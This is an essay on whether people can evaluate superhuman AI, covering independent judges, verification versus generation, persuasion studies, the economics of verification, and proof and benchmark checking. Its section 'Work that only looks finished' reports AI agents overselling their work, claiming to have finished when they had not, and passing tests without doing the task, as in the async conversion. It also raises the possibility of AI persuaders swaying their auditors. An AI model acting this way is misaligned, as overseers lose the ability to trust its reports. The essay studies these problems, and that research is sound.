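Someone who finds the record convincing may say that all this misses the point, because the four fields were never meant as a sample. They show why evaluation worked, and anyone who knows why can say where it will work again. A person who has watched a key open a lock doesn't ask whether it was randomly chosen. Set out in full, the argument runs:

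1. People could evaluate the superhuman systems in all four fields.
2. They could do so because each field had an independent judge, so nobody had to match the system's skill.
3. An independent judge will have the same effect on other tasks.
4. The tasks that matter next have independent judges.

If all four statements are true, people will be able to evaluate superhuman systems at those tasks. The selection effect does little to weaken this argument, because the argument doesn't include an estimate of what share of domains are evaluable. Nobody disputes that people could evaluate the systems in the four fields, at least on the tasks scored, so the argument depends on whether the other statements are true.

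Geddes's warning applies to the claim that independent judges were the cause. The successes alone can't establish this, because every one of them had a judge and evaluation that worked. They also had plentiful data, or a simulator to produce it, and measures that were older than the systems. Isolating the judge's effect requires cases that lack a judge but are otherwise the same.

In chess and weather forecasting, assessments of AI systems became less certain as the standard for judging them became less reliable. The rules of chess settle who won but not how good a mid-game position is, so people struggle to evaluate an engine's judgment of positions, even though the engine, the game and the data are the same. Weather forecasting is a less extreme case, where the AI models' lead on record heat varied with the dataset that Wessel and colleagues treated as the truth.

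Another reason to believe the claim is that the rules of chess apply in the same way however strong the player is. Much of the support for it therefore comes from thinking about what a judge is, as Eddington's second onlooker might have suggested. The famous successes add some assurance that the judges worked in practice.

A judge will not necessarily have the same effect elsewhere, because it settles only the question that people use it to answer. The rules of Go gave the right result for every game KataGo played, but for about three years nobody knew that a strategy involving a ring of stones could beat it.

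The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the tasks that matter next have such judges. Some do, some have a slow or partial one, and some have none.

| Task | Independent judge | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | A proof checker, in seconds | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
| Making a program faster | A clock and a set of tests | Faults on inputs that nobody tested |
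| Finding a drug | A clinical trial, after some years | Rare side effects, and effects that appear after the trial |
| Preventing a disaster decades away | Later events, too late to help | Whether the precaution was what prevented it |
| Choosing which research to fund | None, because nobody sees what the rejected projects would have found | Nearly everything |

The language models that can grade programs for AlphaEvolve don't count as independent judges, because they may share the blind spots of the models that wrote the programs.

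The causal argument is therefore sound for tasks that have a judge, and its conclusion about them is hardly controversial. But people turned to the record for reassurance about tasks without a judge, and the argument provides no evidence about those.

### Why Cotra set Go aside

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew the opposite practical conclusion from the same cause. She proposed that researchers practise supervising "narrowly superhuman" models, which are better than the people around them at some particular task, to prepare for the day when models are better than everyone at nearly everything.

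AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing itself. Cotra called it narrowly superhuman in an extremely strong sense, because it makes moves that top players probably couldn't even recognise as good. But she set it aside as a subject because training it gives people no practice at supervising a player stronger than themselves. A computer can work out exactly and automatically who won, and with enough training that signal can bring out everything the system is capable of, so nobody has to recognise a good move.

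She preferred tasks such as health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a lot of writing about illness, and she thought it might be able to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text plausibly, so it might answer a medical question the way a random internet user would. Health advice also had no equivalent of winning a game that the model could be trained on. Developers could train it on people's examples or ratings instead, but that stops working well if the model could give better advice than people can demonstrate or reliably recognise.

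Researchers distinguish between giving a system the right objective (outer alignment) and getting it to pursue that objective (inner alignment). Cotra argued that Go has no outer alignment problem, though she allowed that an inner one might appear at some scale. The attack on KataGo, published the following year, is a mild reason to be cautious even about Go, because an exact score removed the need for human judgement in KataGo's training but didn't guarantee that the training was thorough.

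A reply to Cotra's proposal suggested that people already have a great deal of experience with the harder situation. A business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract knows what she wants but can't tell whether the contract achieves it, while the lawyer understands contracts but doesn't fully know what she wants. An owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually end up with a better contract. The commenter wrote that this problem has existed for centuries without a good solution. Businesses mostly survive the contracts they get, so the example is better evidence of a persistent drawback than of disaster.

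### Whether checking is easier in general

Leike's principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. If this were always true, a shortage of independent judges would matter less, because people could check superhuman work directly. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the principle rests on a selection effect.

A problem is in NP only if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. People who know some computer science often point to NP, as Leike did, to defend the principle that checking is easier than solving. This evidence supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which Wentworth called rather less impressive.

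His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program can print a word and stop, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Several commenters thought this compared two different things. Generating takes only a single program that halts, which can be an easy one, while verifying, in Wentworth's sense, has to work for any program. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer can't be harder than finding it, because the checker can always work out the answer from scratch.

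The most persistent critic objected on practical grounds that a customer who receives a program that might or might not halt can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. Similarly, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall might get one that is barely taller than that. Telling whether it qualifies would take precision instruments and perhaps some philosophical argument, but the customer can simply ask for a taller pile.

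Other replies made a similar point about proof. If someone multiplies two very large prime numbers, it is extremely hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If that person supplies the factors, a computer can check them almost at once. Likewise, an expert who has to show her reasoning is much easier to check than one who only gives an answer.

Wentworth replied that sending work back fails when somebody is trying to fool the checker. A dishonest supplier will look for a pile of sand that seems tall enough to this particular customer, rather than deliver a borderline one. Wentworth thought that people also select the everyday cases in which checking seems easy, because work that is easy to check is easy to outsource and so more likely to be profitable.

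Another commenter gave an example of engineers doing this on purpose. Many websites don't let visitors write HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece of HTML is harmless. Instead, they offer a simpler format in which harmful code is much harder to write. The owners still can't easily check HTML, but they don't have to, because visitors can't submit it.

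Wentworth's critic then accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program is secure. But, like Leike, he expected AI systems to find the flaws and people to do the easy job of confirming them. He wanted to see a counterexample, a program with a flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after somebody pointed it out.

Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect to notice such programs if they existed, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that they are rare. Sober's likelihoods can be used to estimate how weak. If such programs are common, but there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone would have recognised one by now, the probability of having seen none is 0.9. If there are none, it is 1. The ratio is about 1.1, which is hardly any evidence. It depends on the guess of one in ten, and someone who thought security researchers would very probably have spotted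 one by now would get a much larger ratio.

Wentworth also offered juries as indirect evidence. They are notoriously unreliable, which suggested to him that even when one lawyer points out a flaw in another's case, an ordinary person will be unable to confirm it. A commenter thought other explanations for bad verdicts were more likely, and added that verdicts would have to be compared with the arguments the jury heard rather than the facts of the case. Neither cited data on juries.

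Another commenter raised the strongest objection to the critic's plan. It is easy to confirm that a particular fault exists, but a customer wants to know that there are none, and finding and fixing faults one by one never establishes that. With KataGo, anyone who knew the rules could confirm the ring attack by watching one game, but even after nine rounds of repairs the program was still vulnerable to a new attacker.

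The principle holds up well for work that the buyer can reject if it is unclear and for faults that someone can demonstrate one at a time, but badly for assurances that nothing is wrong, particularly when the supplier may be hiding something. Developers in the four fields asked almost only questions that suit the principle. They asked whether a system had won or how close a prediction had come, and either question could be answered exactly without ruling out every fault.

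In another exchange, Wentworth suggested that the favourable cases share exact formulations of the things people care about. He argued that such formulations make evaluation easy in mathematics, physics and computer science, and that evaluation is not easy without them, even within physics. His opponent agreed that fields differ but thought it far easier to recognise a good formulation than to invent one. If so, people who lack an exact measure today could still recognise a good one if a person or a machine proposed it.

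## Does superhuman ability appear only where success can be measured?

Someone who accepts that selection weakens the record can still take comfort from it. Developers chose problems with a score partly because they needed the score to train a system past human level. If they always need one, superhuman systems will turn up only where people can measure success. In Eddington's terms, the net can't catch small fish, but the sea doesn't contain any. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

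1. To make a system better than any human at a task, developers must train it on a signal that still tells better attempts from worse ones at that level.
2. Whatever supplies this signal can also tell people how good the system's output is.
3. So wherever a system is superhuman, people have a way to judge it.

On this view, Hassabis's requirement of a clear objective limits what his laboratory can build as well as guiding which problems it picks. The selection that makes the record poor evidence would also protect evaluators from facing superhuman systems whose success they can't measure.

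### Verifier's law

The first premise is close to the "verifier's law" that Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed. He claims that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. His reason is that a neural network learns most when its developers can adjust it many times and each adjustment carries a lot of information about what worked. Five properties of a task make this possible:

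1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees which solutions are good.
2. **Speed.** Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. **Scale.** Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. **Low noise.** The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. **Continuous reward.** The check ranks solutions by how good they are, rather than only passing or failing them.

| Property | A move in Go | A predicted protein structure | Advice to raise the pension age |
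|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes, the rules settle who wins the game that follows | Mostly, though floppy proteins have no single shape | No, economists disagree and voters want different things |
| Speed | Fast, since programs can play out the game | Seconds if a laboratory has already measured the shape, months if not | Decades |
| Scale | Thousands of games at once | The whole public database at once | One country, once |
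| Low noise | Poor over one game, good over thousands | Good, up to the error in the measurement | Poor, because much else changes in the meantime |
| Continuous reward | The share of games won after the move | GDT_TS, from 0 to 100 | None, because nobody sees what the alternative would have done |

The Go move does well only because a program can repeat the game. One win is weak evidence that a particular move was good, since a later blunder may have decided the result. But if a program plays 10,000 games from the position after each of two moves, and wins 5,400 after the first and 5,100 after the second, the first is very probably better, at least for players of that program's strength. Wei makes the same point about benchmarks that grade each answer only as pass or fail, since averaging over many answers gives a continuous score.

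Researchers can quickly check a predicted protein structure because crystallographers have already done the slow work of determining the real one. Wei calls this front-loading and compares it to having the answer key to a maths competition. Policy advice is more like his example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

Whether a task has these properties can also depend on who attempts it. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes the task of writing a program that reproduces an experiment and meets 14 requirements. Almost no model before GPT-5 met all of them, so a pass-or-fail check shows no progress for years and then a sudden jump, while a count of requirements met shows steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onward. In 2023 the attempts were so bad that a checker could barely have distinguished between them, and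 the task would have looked unsuitable for training. This supports the reply, since it suggests that a usable measure may arrive along with the ability.

The law is still weaker than the first premise. Wei predicts that AI will solve whatever is easy to check, which doesn't imply that it will solve nothing else. He forecasts a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. A system could be much worse at advising governments than at playing Go and still advise them better than any human adviser.

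His evidence is another selected sample. He observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them, then adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. There are therefore hardly any hard-to-check tasks to compare the solved benchmarks with.

The law seems to hold as a tendency, and the better evidence for it comes from tasks that differ in how hard they are to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025) had language models check proposed solutions. Checking helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and competition maths than on tasks where it takes essentially the same knowledge as answering. An earlier study found that models could improve themselves on sudoku but not on recalling facts. A model can spot two sevens in one row of a sudoku even if it put them there, but if it doesn't know when a treaty was signed,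 it can't tell that its own guess is wrong.

### Ways to train without a score

Developers also build ability by other means, the oldest of which is imitation. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) applies it to creative writing, which has no objective truth to score against. The method works backwards from good pieces to a plausible train of thought that could have produced each one, and a model learns to reason the same way. This depends on good writing that already exists, and AlphaGo's early training showed the limit of copying experts. But a system that has learned from thousands of lawyers, doctors and engineers may know more than any single person, even if it is no better than the best of them at any one thing, and it writes much faster.

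Human ratings are another route, with the limit that Cotra noted in the case of health advice.

*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own confidence instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out these probabilities are. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if one token gets 90% and another 10%, and 0.69 if two tokens get 50% each. The model writes up to 128 answers to the same question, and the method takes the median entropy over the last part of each and picks the answer with the lowest median.

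Choosing this way improved results by 20% over a single attempt on an engineering task that involves turning pictures into computer design files. A related method, which drops unconfident lines of reasoning partway through, raised accuracy on hard maths problems by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Neither method needs an answer key to run. But the researchers knew that the methods worked because their test sets came with answers. On a task without answers, they would have to assume that the model's more confident attempts were still better. The first method can also only choose among attempts that the model has already produced.

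The remaining possibility is transfer, where training on measured tasks also makes a model better at unmeasured ones. Researchers who train models on verifiable rewards mostly test them on verifiable tasks too, according to *Where and What to Reward* (2026), so their results provide little evidence about transfer. Persuasion is a more informative test.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or one of several commercial AI models, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted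 about something non-political, and each persuader's score is how much more participants' opinions shifted than the control group's.

Except for the random members of the public, the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy positions by vote.

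| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 |
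| AI models | 6 | A written instruction to persuade by giving information | about 12.9 |

In coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance. No debater's individual estimate reached the AI average before or after coaching.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence, compared with less than 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

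This is awkward for the first premise, because Hackenburg and colleagues did no persuasion training of their own. They gave commercial models an instruction. Measuring persuasion did play some part, since earlier experiments had shown which kind of instruction shifted opinions most. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises those experiments as finding that factual richness mattered more than personalising the message or using a larger model. But choosing an instruction involves far less optimisation than AlphaZero's millions of adjustments, and the result was still better than world-champion debaters.

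The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

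The number of accurate claims alone explained less, 75%. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. An automated fact-checker rated some models as more accurate than the human persuaders and others as far less accurate.

Persuasion can be measured, but the measure is how far people's opinions moved. A persuader who talked someone out of a well-founded opinion would score as highly as one who talked her into it. Fact-checking helps only partly, because true statements can still make a one-sided case. Nobody has a ground truth for whether a participant ended up with a sounder view of British policy.

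Even judgments of persuasive skill depend on the measure used. *This House Debates AI* tested an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2% of them and came sixth of 21 on average score. The two results don't conflict, because this study used a weaker model and measured who argued better rather than whether listeners changed their opinions.

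The 2026 experiments have limits too. The participants were paid strangers typing to each other, so the experiments didn't test persuasion by a friend or a doctor, or in a face-to-face conversation. In a follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

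Persuasion, unlike protein folding, acts on people's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit them. If so, a superhuman ability that came without task-specific training could impair the judgement people rely on when they have no other measure of success.

### Work that only looks finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the reply some support. Its author found that AI agents often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program couldn't easily check. On the tasks that were hardest to check, such as conceptual writing, the models seemed to barely try.

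In one case, the author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to async, a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The model said that the program didn't use async only when asked directly.

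Having a second AI review the work helped, but the first AI's write-up sometimes misled the reviewers. Review scores could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

These are one person's impressions, mainly of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the author says that using them in unusual ways probably made the problem worse. It isn't always clear whether a model cut a corner or just made a mistake. The author thought it about 70% likely that this behaviour would be much reduced within a year on tasks like those in the post, but very likely that something similar would persist on tasks where experts disagree and a program can't help.

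The post supports the first premise, because the models were worst where checking was hardest, but it counts against the conclusion. According to the reply, people are safe on unmeasured tasks because systems can't get good at them. In the author's experience, however, systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good. The post attributes this to how developers train models on hard-to-check tasks. They use graders that reward the appearance of success, so the models learn something other than what the developers wanted.

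### Two costs and the gap between them

Expense is a problem for the second premise, that a signal good enough for training is good enough for evaluation. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people may disagree about whether a task lasting weeks went well, and that they have the same trouble judging human workers. The abilities people can measure may therefore diverge from the ones they care about.

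Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this idea into a model in which every task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = verifier's wage × feedback delay / verifier's experience

Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn the outcome, which might be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. The delay is a burden because somebody has to answer for the result in the meantime. Experience reduces this burden because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

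They use these costs to define agent measurability, m_A, as the share of tasks that machines can do for less than a person's wage. Human measurability, m_H, is the share of tasks that people can verify for less than they are willing to spend on checking. The measurability gap is m_A − m_H.

Suppose there are five tasks, and people would pay up to £100 to have each one done and up to £100 to have it verified.

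| Task | Cost to automate now | Cost to automate with ten times the computing power | Cost to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of names | £1 | £0.10 | £1 |
| Fix a bug | £50 | £5 | £20 |
| Summarise a long contract | £400 | £40 | £80 |
| Choose a start-up to fund | £700 | £70 | £3,000 |
| Advise on pension policy | £900 | £90 | £20,000 |

At first, machines can affordably do two of the five tasks, so m_A is 0.4. People can affordably verify three, so m_H is 0.6. The gap, m_A − m_H, is −0.2, and people can check everything the machines do. With ten times the computing power, m_A rises to 1 while m_H stays at 0.6. The gap becomes 0.4, and nobody can afford to check the machines when they choose start-ups or advise on pensions.

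The gap can be zero even when an automated task is unverified, because it compares only the sizes of two shares. If machines could do the first two tasks and the pension advice, both shares would be 0.6, but the advice would still be unchecked. Catalini and colleagues also use a "verifiable share", the share of tasks that pass both tests. Here it would be 0.4, because one of the three automated tasks would be unverified.

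They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing and human time doesn't. Hiring better verifiers may not help. If doubling a verifier's experience triples her wage, the cost of verification rises by half. Automation can also make verifiers scarcer, because it takes over the junior work that used to give people experience, and experts' corrections become training data for the next system.

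The model is theoretical, and the widening gap that Catalini and colleagues describe follows largely from their assumptions about growth in computing power and the limits on human time. More computing power lowers the cost of automating every task in the same proportion, including pension advice, where Wei would expect progress to be slow. But in the model, automating a task means optimising a machine-readable metric, which may not be what anyone wanted. The unverified output may be merely plausible, and Catalini and colleagues call its value "counterfeit utility", a term that would also fit the async conversion that passed every test.

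Cheaper verification would close the gap, and Leike hopes AI assistants will provide it. Catalini and colleagues expect that tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to inspect will help, but they distrust AI checkers, which may share blind spots with the agents they check. We can't use the model to resolve this disagreement because it doesn't tell us how far the cost of verification can fall.

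### How much protection is left

The reply holds as a generalisation about where AI is strongest, since the clearest superhuman results come from tasks with most of Wei's five properties. Reed (2026) takes a similar view of the future in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that even fully automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

Superhuman ability is not guaranteed to appear only where success can be measured. The lack of known exceptions is no evidence for this rule, because nobody could recognise an exception without a measure. Persuasion is a useful test case because a measure existed, but researchers apparently didn't need to train a system on it for the system to beat the experts. Similar abilities may exist on tasks that nobody can score.

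The abilities that transferred in that case were speed and knowledge, since the AI models only tied with the debaters when limited to human pace. The reply may still be right about finer judgement, such as seeing which of two research programmes will produce useful results. Speed also makes claims harder to check. If checking a factual claim takes two minutes, checking the 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation takes more than an hour.

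Weak ability on unmeasured work is only partly reassuring. A system that plans badly would presumably also be bad at a long deception, and Redwood's author doesn't think the overselling reflects deliberate sabotage. But people can still be misled by work that is worse than their own if checking it takes too much effort.

People are also likely to use such work whatever its quality. Redwood's author expects developers to hand over much of AI safety research to AI systems, probably in a hurry, and much of that research is open-ended and hard to check. Progress in making the systems more powerful is more often measurable. If AI is good at that work but only appears to be good at safety research, safety research will fall behind while its reports look fine. In April 2026, the author thought the difference was probably modest but expected it to grow.

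## Can measures be built where none exist?

Safety research and pension policy have no clear score today, but neither did protein structure prediction before the 1990s. Someone who trusts the record can reply that people build measures, and that they haven't finished building them for the unmeasured fields. On this view, the four fields started early, and many tasks without a clear score will get one in time. Whether that is reassuring depends on what it takes to build a good measure, and on whether people can do it before AI systems become too capable for their evaluators to judge.

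### What the protein measure took

Protein structure is the best example of a field where people built a measure from almost nothing. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, opened in 1971 with seven proteins and held nearly 200,000 structures by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank* (2022). In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis added CASP, a blind test of structure predictions.

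CASP itself cost little. The US National Institutes of Health grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2023) lists an award of $638,990 for that year. Twenty-six years at that rate would come to about $17 million, though awards in other years may have differed. CASP was cheap to run because laboratories let it use their structures as targets before publication. Its organisers count 1,300 such targets over the first sixteen rounds.

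The archive was the expensive part. *Economic Analysis*, from RCSB PDB, the American group that helps run the archive, puts the cost of replacing its contents at more than $20 billion, assuming $100,000 for each of over 200,000 structures. At that price, replacing CASP's 1,300 targets alone would cost $130 million. Hardly any of this money went on scoring predictions, because each laboratory wanted to know the shape of a particular protein and the measure was a by-product.

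A field whose researchers don't already produce thousands of settled answers would have to pay for them. Renaissance Philanthropy's guide explains that this seldom happens because scientists ask what dataset they could make with a grant of $500,000 to $1 million, rather than what dataset would transform their subject. A single researcher also can't decide which measure a whole community will use.

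A newcomer might not need to spend $20 billion, though. Nielsen describes experiments with OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2 with public code. Its developers retrained it on 10,000 randomly chosen structures instead of about 170,000, and it did about as well. With only 1,000, it slightly outperformed DeepMind's first AlphaFold, from 2018. At $100,000 each, 10,000 structures would cost $1 billion, and the archive had reached that size by 1999. For the next two decades, a lack of methods and computing power probably held back progress more than a lack of data. These results somewhat overstate what a small dataset can do, because OpenFold's developers copied a design that DeepMind had worked out using the full archive.

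*AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award* reports that CASP results had largely plateaued by 2014. Systems first predicted the correct fold for most proteins in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 succeeded two years later, 49 years after the archive opened.

The measure soon began to lose its usefulness. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no improvement on single proteins between 2022 and 2024. They think that for most proteins the predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. For three targets, an assessor was able to suggest corrections to the measured structure by comparing it with the predictions. When the organisers asked laboratories for targets for the 2026 round, they said that a structure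 AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably too easy, and warned that good targets were getting harder to find.

The organisers have since extended the measure to harder problems, but a new measure doesn't always lead to a capable system. CASP added RNA in 2022, but on the 42 RNA targets of 2024 deep learning still did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the archive holds far fewer RNA structures to learn from. The measure was still useful, because the results contradicted claims that deep learning had solved the problem.

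Proteins that move between several shapes are harder to score because no single shape is correct. CASP's organisers calculate what a low-resolution experiment, such as scattering X-rays off the protein in solution, would record if the predicted set of shapes were right, and compare that with the actual measurements. This does test the prediction, but less strictly, because different sets of shapes can fit the same low-resolution data.

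### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians have long judged new proofs by reading them, which can take experts months. Proof assistants let a computer check them instead. The best known, Lean, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for that check.

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, an author first writes down what "even" means: a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The author then types the statement and supplies the steps:

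1. Call the two numbers m and n. Since both are even, m = a + a and n = b + b for some a and b.
2. Then m + n = (a + a) + (b + b).
3. Rearranging gives (a + b) + (a + b), which is a number added to itself, so m + n is even.

Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or a theorem it has already checked. Here the third step relies on an earlier theorem that numbers can be added in any order. If one step has no justification, Lean rejects the whole proof. The procedure is the same for three steps or three million, whoever or whatever wrote them. Like the rules of chess, it provides an independent way to judge the result.

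Lean checks a proof against the statement the author typed, which may not be the one the author meant. For example, no number stays the same when 1 is subtracted from it. But Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, and subtraction among them stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. An author who carelessly types the question about natural numbers can prove that such a number exists, and Lean will accept the proof. Contradictory assumptions in a theorem cause the same problem, because any conclusion follows from them.

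Someone therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. The Jagged Frontier's online essay *The Verifier and Nature* points out that a proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

### The proofs of 2026

These distinctions began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026, because AI companies released proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. About 10,000 cooperating AI agents found it in less than four days, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the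 Czech business newspaper e15.

| Result | Announced | What is public | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 8 September | A paper and a Lean proof | The Lean proof and the paper don't match |
| More than 700 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Early October | The manuscripts, many with Lean proofs | OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | The model's output | Experts have begun working out what the results mean |
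| First half of the Yang–Mills problem (OpenAI) | 26 October | About 1 million lines of Lean | Five physicists are satisfied, but the written proof is unpublished |
| Riemann Hypothesis (an Anthropic mathematician, with Claude) | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean | Several proof checkers accept it, and mathematicians are studying it |

The Navier–Stokes release shows how a formal proof can lend credibility to an argument it doesn't verify. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found in October that the Lean proof does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds, but Lean has not checked the proof in the paper.

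For Yang–Mills, a theory of subatomic forces, the question was whether the equations have a sound mathematical footing. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and they checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This is a strong example of Leike's principle, since five people could vouch for a result in about two weeks without fully understanding the argument. The second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, remains open.

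The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of it in Lean, without an ordinary paper. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that they had run it through several proof checkers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all of those programs had unnoticed bugs. The formal statement could also contain a mistake, though that is unlikely for a conjecture so short and so closely studied. Meanwhile, mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared months earlier.

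Lean does not measure how much a proof helps people understand. e15 reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that OpenAI's manuscripts included 16 problems he had worked on for years. A group that campaigns for human mathematics called the release a show of force and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Anyone who values mathematics for its explanations can accept that all the formal proofs are correct and still think the score leaves out what matters most.

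Some companies hope to use the same combination of AI and proof checking on chips, aircraft controls and nuclear plants. There too, the statement being proved could differ from what people meant. A proof could show that an autopilot meets its written specification, but not that the specification covers every danger.

### Tests as an answer key for software

Measures seem almost as easy to build for software as for mathematics, because programmers already write automatic tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, contains real problem reports from public software projects, along with the changes that programmers made to fix them. A model receives a report and the old code and writes its own fix. The benchmark then runs the project's tests to check whether the fix works. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen the problems, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

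A test can reject a correct fix or accept a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked to make a form refuse negative ages, and the original programmer's fix displayed "Age must be positive". A test that looks for those exact words will fail a model whose form displays "Please enter a valid age", although that fix is just as good. A test that tries only −5 will pass a model that blocks −5 and lets −6 through.

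In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and stopped recommending the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The original fixes, which served as the answers, had always been public.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed. If the other 362 were all sound, the rate would be about 16%. Auditing failures also tends to find tests that are too strict and mostly miss those that are too lax, since lax tests let models pass. Lax tests are the more worrying fault if the concern is work that only looks finished, like the async conversion in which every test passed.

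SWE-bench Verified had lasted about 18 months. Experienced developers had screened every problem by hand, and they still let many bad tests through.

### Looking for contradictions

Some questions have no answer key, and nobody knows how to make one. Searching a model's answers for contradictions, as Fluri and colleagues proposed, is a partial substitute. Each check pairs a relation between several questions, which a person can verify, with a relation that must then hold between the true answers. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. An evaluator can catch a violation before the tournament starts, without knowing how good the teams are.

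They tested the idea on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules:

- Swapping the two sides' positions shouldn't change the rating for the player whose turn it is.
- Rotating or reflecting a board that has no pawns and no castling shouldn't change it.
- Playing a forced move, the only legal one, shouldn't change it.
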